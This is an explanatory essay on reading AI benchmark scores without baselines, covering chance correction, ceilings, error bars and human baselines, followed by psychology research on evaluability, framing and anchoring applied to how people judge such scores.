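# Reading AI evaluation scores that come without baselines or reference points

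## What a score has to be compared with

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the system a set of questions, tasks or attacks, grades the responses and adds up the grades to get a score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers, officials and journalists use them to judge whether the model is capable, useful or risky. The score alone doesn't support any of those judgements. Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores.

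Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 400 four-option questions about laboratory biology. A reader who thinks of school marks would see a weak pass, while one who knows that the previous model got 35% would see a large improvement. A reader who had hoped to let the model advise technicians unsupervised would focus on the 160 wrong answers.

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 61.0% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 hard problems in condensed matter theory. Low scores of this kind suggested that the best language models still struggle with advanced physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check the problems and the answer key. They repaired 29 problems, dropped one and tested the model again, and it scored 87.2%. The team attributes most of the model's apparent weakness to flaws in the test. They maintain that the physics stayed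 as hard as before, though some repairs may have made a problem easier as well as clearer, for example by supplying a missing assumption that the model would otherwise have had to guess.

A *baseline* is a result on the same test from something else: random guessing, a group of people, an earlier or rival model, or a control group. A *reference point* is the value a reader uses to judge whether a number is good or bad, whether someone supplied that value or the reader imagined it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes baselines as reference points, and they often are, but a reader who judges a score by school marks has a reference point without a baseline. The *reference class* is the group of systems, people or situations that the comparison draws on, such as biology undergraduates or models released this year. *Evaluability* is psychologists' term for how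 easily people can judge a value good or bad on its own.

### Guessing, broken questions and luck

The *chance level* is the score that random guessing would earn. With four options it is 25%, so a guesser would get about 100 of the 400 questions right, and the model's 60% includes some of that luck. The usual correction asks how far the model got along the stretch between guessing and a perfect score:

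corrected score = (score − chance level) / (100 − chance level) = (60 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 47%

Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models, works through these same numbers in its help page *Scores Normalization*. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (2023), a review of exam scoring by Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, traces the idea to a 1924 rule that subtracts 1/(n − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where n is the number of options. With four options, 240 right answers minus a third of the 160 wrong ones gives about 187 points out of 400, which is again 47%.

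The correction for guessing depends heavily on the number of options. A raw score of 60% becomes 20% on true-or-false questions and 50% on questions with five options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, mixes questions with different numbers of options, so it applies the correction to each question separately.

The formula assumes that test-takers either know the answer or guess blindly, but Kanzow and colleagues point out that most examinees have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, and then guessed at random between the other two, would score 50% raw and 33% corrected without knowing a single answer. The corrected score of 47% is therefore a fairer position on the scale than the raw 60%, but it is not the share of questions the model "knows".

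A score also has to be compared with the *ceiling*, the highest score attainable in practice, which can be below 100% if the answer key has errors or some tasks are broken. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 of the 400 questions. A model that knew every answer would be marked wrong on those 40, so the ceiling is 90%. Guessing would still match the marked option a quarter of the time, so a score of 60% is corrected to (60 − 25) / (90 − 25), or about 54%.

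An error rate of a tenth is plausible. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular knowledge test covering 57 subjects, contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled. Graders also introduce errors. On one physics test, Ansari and colleagues found that an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

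Models can pass some broken tasks, though, so a test's error rate doesn't directly give a ceiling on scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, are broken, yet frontier models had reached 80.3% on its public tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score came from broken ones. Some of those have checks so lax that an incomplete solution passes, which raises scores.

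Then there is the luck of which questions the test happens to contain. Another 400 questions on the same subject would have produced a slightly different score, and *sampling error* is the name for this variation. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For answers marked simply right or wrong, his formula is:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 2.4 points

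A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about ±5 points, so the model's score on the larger pool plausibly lies between 55% and 65%. Correcting for chance rescales the interval along with the score, widening it to roughly 40% to 53%. The standard error is larger still when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key, and adding more questions wouldn't correct them.

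### What novices, experts and an earlier model add

Now suppose the evaluator also has scores from a group of novices, a group of experts and the developer's previous model.

| Who answered | Raw score | Corrected for chance | Corrected, with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Novices | 34% | 12% | 14% |
| Earlier model | 35% | 13% | 15% |
| The model | 60% | 47% | 54% |
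| Experts | 70% | 60% | 69% |

The novice and expert scores are *human baselines*, the measured performance of a described group of people on the test under stated conditions. The novice score shows only that the model answered far more of these questions correctly than these novices did, not that a novice using the model would do as well as the model. The novices also barely beat guessing, which could mean that the questions are hard for outsiders or that bored volunteers clicked through them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a poorly motivated human sample sets the baseline too low and makes a model look riskier than it is.

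The expert figure shows that the model scored ten points below these experts. Whether that counts as "near expert level" depends partly on the scale. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how researchers commonly rescale video game scores so that random play is 0 and human level is 100. On that scale the invented model scores 78. If the evaluator had recruited narrower specialists who averaged 85%, the same answers would score 58.

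"Human" samples in AI research are often whoever was easy to get. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, mention graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers, and argue that any claim of human-level performance depends on the test and on the people sampled. They propose estimating how the whole world population would do on each question. This requires a language model to extrapolate from the groups that researchers have tested, so the broader baseline is itself an estimate. It is easier to state which human population serves as the reference, as *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends.

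The 25-point gain over the earlier model's 35% supports a claim of progress, because the sampling error on the difference is about ±7 points, too small for luck in the choice of questions to explain the gain. A four-point gap with a rival at 64% would be within the error. That would still be true under the more sensitive analysis that Miller recommends, which compares two models question by question and reduces the error to about ±5 points if their results correlate at 0.5. Published rankings contain many such ties. *The Verification Tax* (2026) re-examined the published scores of older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could not statistically separate any of the three pairs it compared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

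Progress is also hard to express as a ratio, so percentage points are safer. If guessing would score 25%, a rise from 35% to 60% multiplies the raw score by 1.7 but the score corrected for chance by 3.5.

All of this assumes that both models took the test in the same *harness*, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits an evaluator uses to run a model. Changing even one limit can change a score greatly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model twice on a set of school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. With a limit of eight tokens (word fragments), it scored 0.08% because every answer was cut off. With a limit of 1,024, it scored 93.18%. Verma advises reading a result as "a sentence, not a scalar", with the conditions included.

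### Better than others, good enough, or dangerous

Readers can easily confuse three questions about the 60%: how good the model is relative to others, whether it is good enough for a particular use, and whether it is dangerous. Each question needs its own reference point, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Test designers have long distinguished between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced readings of a score. A norm-referenced reading compares the score with those of a population, while a criterion-referenced reading ties it to what the test-taker can do. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives the example of a programmer who scores 38 on a debugging test. That score is ordinary if the average developer scores 42, but very poor if the average is 400. An employer would care little about the average, though, if a score of 38 means that the person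 can only open a debugger.

Leaderboards are norm-referenced, meaning they compare a model with other models. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that the AI field relies too much on this kind of comparison, since there is no stable population of models to serve as the norm, and urges a move to fixed standards. It acknowledges that fixed standards require a much better understanding of the property being measured.

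For a particular use, a score should be compared with what the job requires and with whatever does the job now. A 60% score might be fine for drafting quiz questions that a teacher will check, but hopeless for unattended advice at the bench. A buyer can turn the requirement into a *threshold*, the score at which a conclusion or an action follows. If the threshold is 62%, the invented model's score is too low, but its interval of 55% to 65% extends above the threshold. Adding questions helps less than one might expect. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated exams with a pass mark set at 50% knowledge. Candidates with 45% knowledge still passed a 300-question exam 9% of the time.

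Judging danger from a score requires a threshold that someone has tied to harm, and the model's relative standing is a poor substitute. If the worry is about people who know far less than experts, a model that trails experts by ten points is only mildly reassuring. The relevant comparison is between how far those people could get with the model and how far they could get without it. The average score may also be the wrong statistic, because a person who can recognise a right answer can ask again after a wrong one. In the corrected physics test, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.2% over four attempts but solved 98.0% of the problems at least once.

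McCaslin and colleagues use 60% as an example of a score whose meaning for real-world risk is unclear. They also describe a "ratcheting" effect. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, scores of 35%, 43%, 51% and 60% look like modest steps, and the developer never has to report that the last model has closed most of the gap with the experts.

Scores for bad behaviour also lack a reference point. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium that writes AI tests, notes that 5% unsafe responses does not in itself indicate low or high risk. The working group wanted to convert such percentages into grades from "low risk" to "high risk" and considered dozens of ways to do it. Fixed cut-offs were easy to understand, but the group had little evidence on where to set them.

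### What drops out on the way to the public

Most capability and safety scores first appear in a *model report* (also called a system card or model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Some then go onto a leaderboard, which Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* defines as a ranking of models by their performance on given tasks. Journalists take figures from both.

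As a score passes from paper to headline, the comparison with rival models is the most likely to be kept, since a ranking consists of little else. Error bars are often missing even from the original paper. Miller describes a "highest number is best" habit in which authors print the top result in bold without testing whether the lead is real. Human baselines are reported inconsistently. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports may omit them where they would be highly relevant, or claim a result "above human average" without defining whose average. Headlines often leave out which people the score was compared with, and Romero and colleagues trace part of the contradiction between "AI beats humans" and "AI falls short of humans" to differences in the tasks and in the people sampled.

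The ceiling is the hardest reference point to report with a score, because often nobody knows it when the score comes out. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) warns that scores near the top of a test now influence investment and policy, though they often fail to separate models in ways that matter in practice. A score can also circulate for a long time before anyone finds the flaw in the test, as happened with the programming test SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the test became a standard figure in model releases after OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI gave it up as unreliable and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It has since retracted that recommendation too, because of broken tasks.

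## Hsee's dictionaries: judging a number with nothing beside it

Readers often form an opinion of a system from a score without any of these comparisons. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people judge an isolated number, using examples such as second-hand books, ice cream and exam results. Much of this work goes back to Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary.

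Hsee described two dictionaries, both published in 1993. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover but was otherwise like new. The 116 participants, unpaid students from two universities in Chicago, imagined they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50. Each received one of three questionnaires at random. One described both dictionaries and asked for a price for each, which psychologists call *joint evaluation*. The other two each described one dictionary, A or B, as the only one in the shop, which is *separate evaluation*.

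Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B, and the average gap was about seven times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance. Students who saw only one offered about $24 on average for A and $20 for B, so the order reversed. The $4 gap is weak evidence on its own, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two groups valued the dictionaries equally. Hsee's case depends on the change between the two situations, which was about four and a half times its standard error. Retellings can leave out this distinction. Slovic (2007), for example, describes the price for A as "much higher" when each dictionary was judged alone.

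### How a number loses its influence

A student who sees only dictionary B knows that more entries are better, but not whether 20,000 is a lot for a music dictionary. The number therefore has little effect on what she offers, and 10,000 would have made much the same impression. She can tell that a torn cover is bad without a comparison, so the cover largely determines her price. If she then sees dictionary A as well, she learns that B has twice as many entries, and the number starts to matter. Her opinion of the cover changes much less, because she could already judge it.

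Under the *evaluability hypothesis*, a feature that is hard to judge by itself has less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, while a feature that is easy to judge has more. If preferences reverse, people should therefore favor the option with the better hard-to-judge feature when they see both options, and the one with the better easy-to-judge feature when they see only one at a time.

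Hsee tested that prediction on 112 students who imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. The students knew their own university's grading scale but not what counted as a lot of KY programs. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the average salaries in their review of this research, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. When the candidates were judged together, the salary was $33,200 for the more experienced candidate and $31,200 for the one with better grades. When each was judged alone, the more experienced candidate's salary was $26,800 and the other's was $32,700.

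In one experiment, Hsee changed how easily people could judge a feature and left the products alone. This is the best answer to the objection that he simply picked features that happened to produce reversals. He asked 202 students to price two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Students who knew nothing more about the ratings offered $228 for the better-sounding machine and $204 for the one that held more discs when the two were shown side by side, but $212 and $256 when each was shown alone.

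The rest of the 202 students also read a sentence saying that most CD changers had ratings from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). The reversal disappeared, and these students valued the better-sounding machine more whether they saw both machines ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177). On a scale from 1 to 4, they still put their own ability to judge a distortion rating at only 2.53 on average, against 1.98 among students who hadn't read the sentence.

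In an experiment with televisions, Hsee produced a reversal by explaining one of two obscure numbers. Each set had a "clarity" rating and a "warranty" rating. When neither rating was explained, people ranked the sets the same way whether they judged them separately or together. After Hsee explained that the warranty rating was a number of months, the set with the longer warranty got the higher average price when the sets were judged separately, and the set with the clearer picture got it when they were judged together. The explanation gave the warranty rating more influence and the clarity rating less.

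### An exam score with no average and no range

The experiment most similar to reading a bare AI score appears in the 1999 review. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had taken an invented exam. The students knew that it was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. The researchers varied the applicant's score and what else the students knew about the exam.

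| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students given no further information, an extra 300 points raised the rating by only 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who knew the average divided the scores into good and bad, but they didn't reliably rate 1,400 above 1,300. Only those who knew the range gave four clearly different ratings. Each cell of the table holds only about 25 students, so the figures are rough, but the pattern matches the hypothesis. It also suggests that one comparison may be less useful than it looks, because a reader who knows only the average can tell that a score is above it, but not whether the lead is large.

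People can show the same insensitivity to numbers that everyone understands. Hsee and colleagues recount a 1992 survey on saving migrating birds from uncovered oil ponds. Three separate groups offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People knew what 20,000 meant but not whether it was a large number of bird deaths.

An AI score in per cent may be easier to judge than a score on the invented exam. Slovic argues that people find proportions and probabilities easy to judge because they have a lower bound, an upper bound and a midpoint between bad and good. Attribute framing and changes of denominator exploit this. So a reader may not ignore a bare 60%, but may judge it against the wrong scale. GPT-5.6-Sol's original 61.0% in physics was clearly a little above half, but the flawed problems made that a poor guide to its ability. Scores in points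 or on other open-ended scales are closer to the invented exam.

### Seven ounces of ice cream for more than eight

In the dictionary experiment, people could reasonably disagree about whether extra entries make up for a torn cover. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) also describes an experiment without that ambiguity, in which 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces into a 10-ounce cup, and the other piled 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7. Students who saw both reversed that order, offering $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7. Life-size drawings without measurements produced a similar reversal.

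Hsee also asked people to value two dinnerware sets. One had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces. People who saw only one set valued the smaller at an average of $32.69 and the larger at $23.25. People who saw both valued the larger slightly more, at $32.03 against $29.70. Hsee says that nobody knowingly preferred less. People who saw only one option compared the amount with whatever was most convenient, which was the size of the cup for ice cream and the total number of pieces for dinnerware.

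The easiest comparison to make can also be with other products in the same category. Students in a third experiment rated the generosity of a friend who had given them either a $55 wool coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, or a $45 wool scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. The scarf-giver got 5.63 out of 6 and the coat-giver 5.00. A range helps only if it comes from the right reference class. The range of distortion ratings had helped people judge the CD changers consistently, but the price ranges here led students to rate the cheaper gift as more generous, because each range covered only the gift's own category.

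These effects have replicated fairly well. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 participants, following a plan registered in advance. The table gives effect sizes, meaning the average difference divided by the spread of people's answers.

| Comparison | Original | Replication |
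|---|---|---|
| Scarf over coat, seen alone | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Smaller ice cream, seen alone | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Smaller dinnerware set, seen alone | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Larger ice cream, seen together | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Larger dinnerware set, seen together | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The less-is-better effect appeared every time, though the ice cream effect was less than half its original size. The expected preference for more in joint evaluation was weaker, and for dinnerware it was too small to distinguish from zero. The two joint rows use slightly different measures for the original and the replication, so they are only roughly comparable. This mismatch between the main effect and the joint evaluation results prompted a conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). The joint evaluation results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to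 prevent misreadings by printing two results side by side. The replication did not include the dictionary experiment.

The pattern also appears outside the student questionnaire. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) lists the economist John List's example with baseball cards. People tended to put a higher value on ten valuable cards than on the same ten plus three cheaper ones when judging one package alone, but they favored the larger package when comparing the two directly.

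### What a specialist carries in memory

In 2010 Hsee and Zhang extended the hypothesis into *General Evaluability Theory*, an account of when people respond to differences in something they care about, such as income, petrol prices or temperature. In this theory, how easily people can judge a value depends on the evaluation mode (alone or side by side), their knowledge, and the nature of the attribute (whether they have an inborn response to it or have to learn what counts as good). People can tell that a room is too cold without a reference table, but they can't judge a distortion rating until they learn the usual range. People also have to learn what counts as a good AI score, so a reader who sees one alone can judge it only from what they already know.

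The main reply to worries about bare scores is that people who use them professionally already know what to compare them with. Hsee and colleagues stress that no attribute is hard to judge in itself. Most people find a score on the GMAT, the business school entrance test, hard to judge, but anyone familiar with the distribution of scores can judge it easily. Hsee likewise expected people in the ice cream business to price a serving by its weight and ignore the cup, though he didn't test any. Someone who follows an AI benchmark closely may remember what last year's models scored and not need to see those scores again.

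The reply is sound, but it applies only to readers with a quite narrow kind of knowledge. The 1999 review gives the example of a traveller who hears that a hotel room abroad costs $50. The traveller knows what $50 is worth, but can't tell whether the price is good without knowing what other hotels there charge. A virologist who reads a model's score on a virology test is in a similar position, because she may know the subject very well and still have no idea what other models or other virologists scored. Even a benchmark specialist can remember only what someone has measured. Before people found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a specialist who knew all the past scores still couldn't have used them to work out the right ceiling.

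### Other explanations

According to the evaluability hypothesis, people mostly ignore a number that is hard to judge. *Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019), which draws on 14 studies, describes how they may try to judge it instead. People first look for a reference value on the same attribute, such as an average or another product's figure. If they find none, they may use another attribute of the same object. They tend to compare the two values directly when the number is fairly easy to judge and the formats are similar. When the number is hard to judge and the formats differ, they tend to infer whether it is high or low from how good the other attribute seems and how closely they think the two attributes are related.

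Suppose a model scores 60% on biology and 85% on mathematics. A reader might compare them and conclude that 60% is poor, though the biology test may be harder. If the same model writes beautifully and has 1,310 points on an unfamiliar scale, the reader might infer that 1,310 is a high score. In both cases the reader forms an opinion of the score without any information about the test. That opinion could be harder to correct than indifference, because a reader who has one has less reason to look for a baseline.

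Another challenge to the evaluability account concerns why people change their minds when they see two options together. In a 1992 experiment, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When the options were side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but when each option was shown alone, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. On the evaluability account, this happens because $600 is hard to judge alone, while unequal treatment is easy to resent. Max Bazerman, who worked on the experiment, and two colleagues later proposed that people *want* equality but think they *should* take the larger sum, and that direct comparison makes it harder to ignore what they think they should do.

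Hsee had a similar idea, called elastic justification, which holds that considerations people can't justify influence them more when it is unclear what they ought to do. Hsee and colleagues accept that the want/should account may explain the dispute, but they object that it is hard to say in advance whether grades or programming experience is the "should". They also object that the account doesn't explain why one sentence about distortion ratings should remove a reversal. Li and Hsee returned to the distinction in 2019, separating justifiability from evaluability. This distinction matters for AI scores because a buyer who sees two models together might choose the one with the higher score because it is easier to defend, and still have no idea what the score means.

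Seeing options together can also change how good all of them look. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* reports on six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc, who started from the "natural reference", or whatever comes to mind as average for a kind of product. Products better than that reference looked more attractive when seen alone, while worse ones looked more attractive when seen together. Hsee's illustration is a free holiday in Paris or Hawaii. Either would please most people, but someone who has to choose notices that Paris has no Waikiki Beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower. Two poor products can look better together because each has some advantage over the other. The 1999 review points out that differences in evaluability don't explain this effect, since the ranking of the two products stays the same.

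Joint evaluation is not necessarily the correct way to judge, either. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either mode is reliable, and warns that joint evaluation can give too much weight to features that barely affect people's actual experience. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two loudspeakers, buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better, and then lives with the ugliness at home, where there is nothing to compare the sound with. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, trace to a 2004 paper by Hsee and Zhang a similar argument that people choose in joint evaluation and then experience the result in something closer to separate evaluation. A two-point lead on an AI leaderboard may likewise decide which model someone chooses but make little difference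 when they use it.

### One AI score by itself

None of these experiments used an AI score, so applying their results to AI evaluations is inference. The participants were mostly students with little at stake, judging goods and applicants they would never see. Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 1,310 on a test most readers have never heard of, and includes a video of the model explaining a contract in fluent English. If people treat the score as the students treated the invented exam, most will base their opinion on the video.

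The closest evidence for that comes from research on teaching. Hsee and colleagues describe the "Dr. Fox" studies, in which students rated slick lecturers who presented little substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. In a 1984 review of those studies, Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness in isolation but lack a frame of reference for how much content a lecture should have. Similarly, most readers can judge whether a model sounds articulate, but few know how many hard questions it should get right.

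Rank should also influence readers more than the score does, because "first" and "ninth" are easy to judge alone. The scarf and the coat suggest that readers will pay more attention to rank than to category, so "best among small open models" could impress them more than "ninth overall" even if the ninth-placed model is far better. The evidence that round numbers affect readers is weaker. The students who knew the exam's range seemed to treat its midpoint as the line between good and bad, so a rise from 48% to 52% may look more important than one from 52% to 56%.

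These habits also give developers reasons to be selective about what they publish next to a score. Hsee advised manufacturers to seek direct comparison when their advantage is hard to judge and to avoid it when their advantage is obvious. A developer with a mediocre score and an impressive demonstration would therefore benefit from publishing no baseline. The dinnerware seller would have done better to throw away the cups and saucers, and a developer with many good results and a few bad ones might similarly be tempted to leave out the bad ones.

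A simple experiment could test this inference. Researchers would give two groups the same announcement, with a score of 1,310 in one version and 1,190 in the other, and ask each group how capable the model is. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that both groups will give nearly the same answer unless the announcement also includes the range of scores.

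## Ground beef and lives saved: how wording and denominators move a judgement

A model that gets 80% of its answers right gets 20% wrong, and whoever reports the result must choose which figure to give. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, mostly with food, medicine and sport. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate ground beef on several qualities. Some read that the beef was "75% lean" and others that it was "25% fat". Both labels describe the same meat, but those who read "75% lean" rated it more favorably.

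The gap narrowed after people tasted the beef. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which an opinion is a weighted average of separate impressions. As an invented example, suppose that from the label alone, one person would rate the beef 7 out of 10 and another would rate it 5. If both then think it tastes like a 6, and give taste and label equal weight, their ratings become 6.5 and 5.5. By the same reasoning, the wording of a score should matter less to someone who has worked with the model for a month than to someone who has only read the announcement.

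The framing effect can persist even when people taste the food. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997) ran a taste test, reported in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, using chocolate in realistic packaging that described it as either "80% fat-free" or "20% fat". The label affected women's judgements but not men's, apparently because the women paid more attention to fat content.

*Attribute framing* means describing the same quantity positively or negatively, as these labels do. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, separated it from *risky-choice framing*, in which the wording affects a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. (Their third type, goal framing, concerns how to persuade people to do something, for example by stressing either the benefits of a screening test or the cost of skipping it.)

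Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known risky-choice problem in 1981, and Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021) recount it in *The effect of attribute framing on consumers’ attitudes and intentions toward food*. In the problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option, although the outcomes were the same. This difference may come partly from what the descriptions leave out, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 versions of such problems and reports that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether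 the options mention the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both.

A reader who judges one model by one percentage faces attribute framing. Risky-choice framing would apply if a hospital had to choose between a dependable old model and a new one that might do much better or much worse.

### How much the wording matters

Holford, Juanchich and Sirota, in *Characteristics of quantifiers moderate the framing effect*, put the average effect size of attribute framing at about 0.4, in the same units as the replication of Hsee's experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the positive wording would give a higher rating than one who saw the negative wording about 61% of the time. Holford and colleagues took the 0.4 figure from two meta-analyses, one of which gives only 0.26 when it weights more precise studies more heavily.

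McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants, and found an effect of 0.50 when separate groups saw the two wordings. The published studies showed signs of publication bias (experiments with weak results were probably less likely to appear in print), so the true effect may be smaller.

Wording may also change people's opinions more than their intentions. Dolgopolova and colleagues combined 25 articles on food, including some that compared broad messages about benefits and harms instead of two versions of one percentage. Positive wording improved people's attitudes to the food, but its average effect on their intentions was close to zero. The team looked for studies of what people did and found none. If AI scores work similarly, describing a model as "80% correct" might make it seem better without leading many more people to subscribe.

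Researchers disagree about whether wording matters less near the top of the scale, where many AI scores now lie. Holford and colleagues cite three studies in which the gap in judgements between 95% lean and 5% fat was as large as the gap between 75% lean and 25% fat, and three in which it was smaller. "5% fat" may sound only slightly bad, because it is a small amount of a bad thing. In their first experiment, 190 people judged food that provided 70% of their daily "energy" to be healthier than food that provided 70% of their daily "calories". At 20%, the food described in calories seemed healthier. A developer with a low failure rate may therefore lose little by reporting that rate instead of its success rate.

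Replacing numbers with words might strengthen framing, but there is little evidence that it does. Holford and colleagues describe one study of prenatal testing in which people were more likely to want the test when told they had a "moderate" chance of a baby with cystic fibrosis than when told they had a "high" chance of a baby without it. The framing made no such difference when the chances were given as 25% and 75%. Two other studies didn't find that words strengthened the effect.

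### Ninety-eight per cent of 150 lives

Percentages and counts can also produce different judgements. The online essay *The Affect Heuristic* describes a study in which Slovic and colleagues gave two groups the arguments for and against buying new airport safety equipment, and asked them to rate their support from 0 to 20. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives, and the other read that it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is 147. Average support was 10.4 for saving 150 lives and 13.6 for saving 98% of them.

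People can tell that 98% is close to the best possible, but 150 lives, like 20,000 dictionary entries, is hard to judge on its own. The preference for a high proportion over a large number is called *proportion dominance*, and it can appear even when people see how many are at risk. In *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, Mata (2016) studied people who would rather save 10 lives out of 10 than 10 out of 100, and attributed the preference to faulty deliberation.

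The airport result is harder to call a mistake. People who read "150 lives" didn't know how many were at risk, and for all they knew the equipment would fail to save thousands of others. Those who read "98% of 150" knew it would save nearly everyone, so they knew more about how well it works. But that doesn't justify giving more support to a measure that saves three fewer people.

Suppose two companies test their models on large programs. One announces that its model found 150 bugs, and the other that its model found 98% of the 150 bugs engineers had planted. If readers respond as Slovic's participants did, the second model will impress them more. But they can't tell which model is better, because nobody knows how many bugs the first one missed.

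### Numerators and stray numbers

A larger denominator (the total) can make a risk seem worse, because it makes the numerator larger too. For *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi had participants rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death, varying the death rate and whether it was expressed per 100 or per 10,000 people. According to *How to make a risk seem riskier*, the same participants saw the different versions and consistently gave higher ratings to risks expressed per 10,000. They judged cancer riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high. The usual explanation is that people focus on the number of deaths and neglect the total.

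The death rates in the experiment came from other people's guesses, so participants may have had little reason to take them seriously. Still, the result suggests that "130 failures in 10,000 attempts" could alarm readers more than "2 in 100", though the second rate is higher. Readers risk making this error whenever they compare attack success rates from reports that use different totals.

In a "1 in X" format, a larger X means a smaller risk. For example, 1 in 50 is half the risk of 1 in 25. The format may also affect how people judge a risk. Holford and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Windschitl and Wells in which people perceived a 1 in 10 chance differently from a 10 in 100 chance when they described the likelihood in words. A common denominator avoids both problems because readers need to compare only the numerators.

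Even a number with no connection to the question can affect an estimate, an effect called *anchoring*. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

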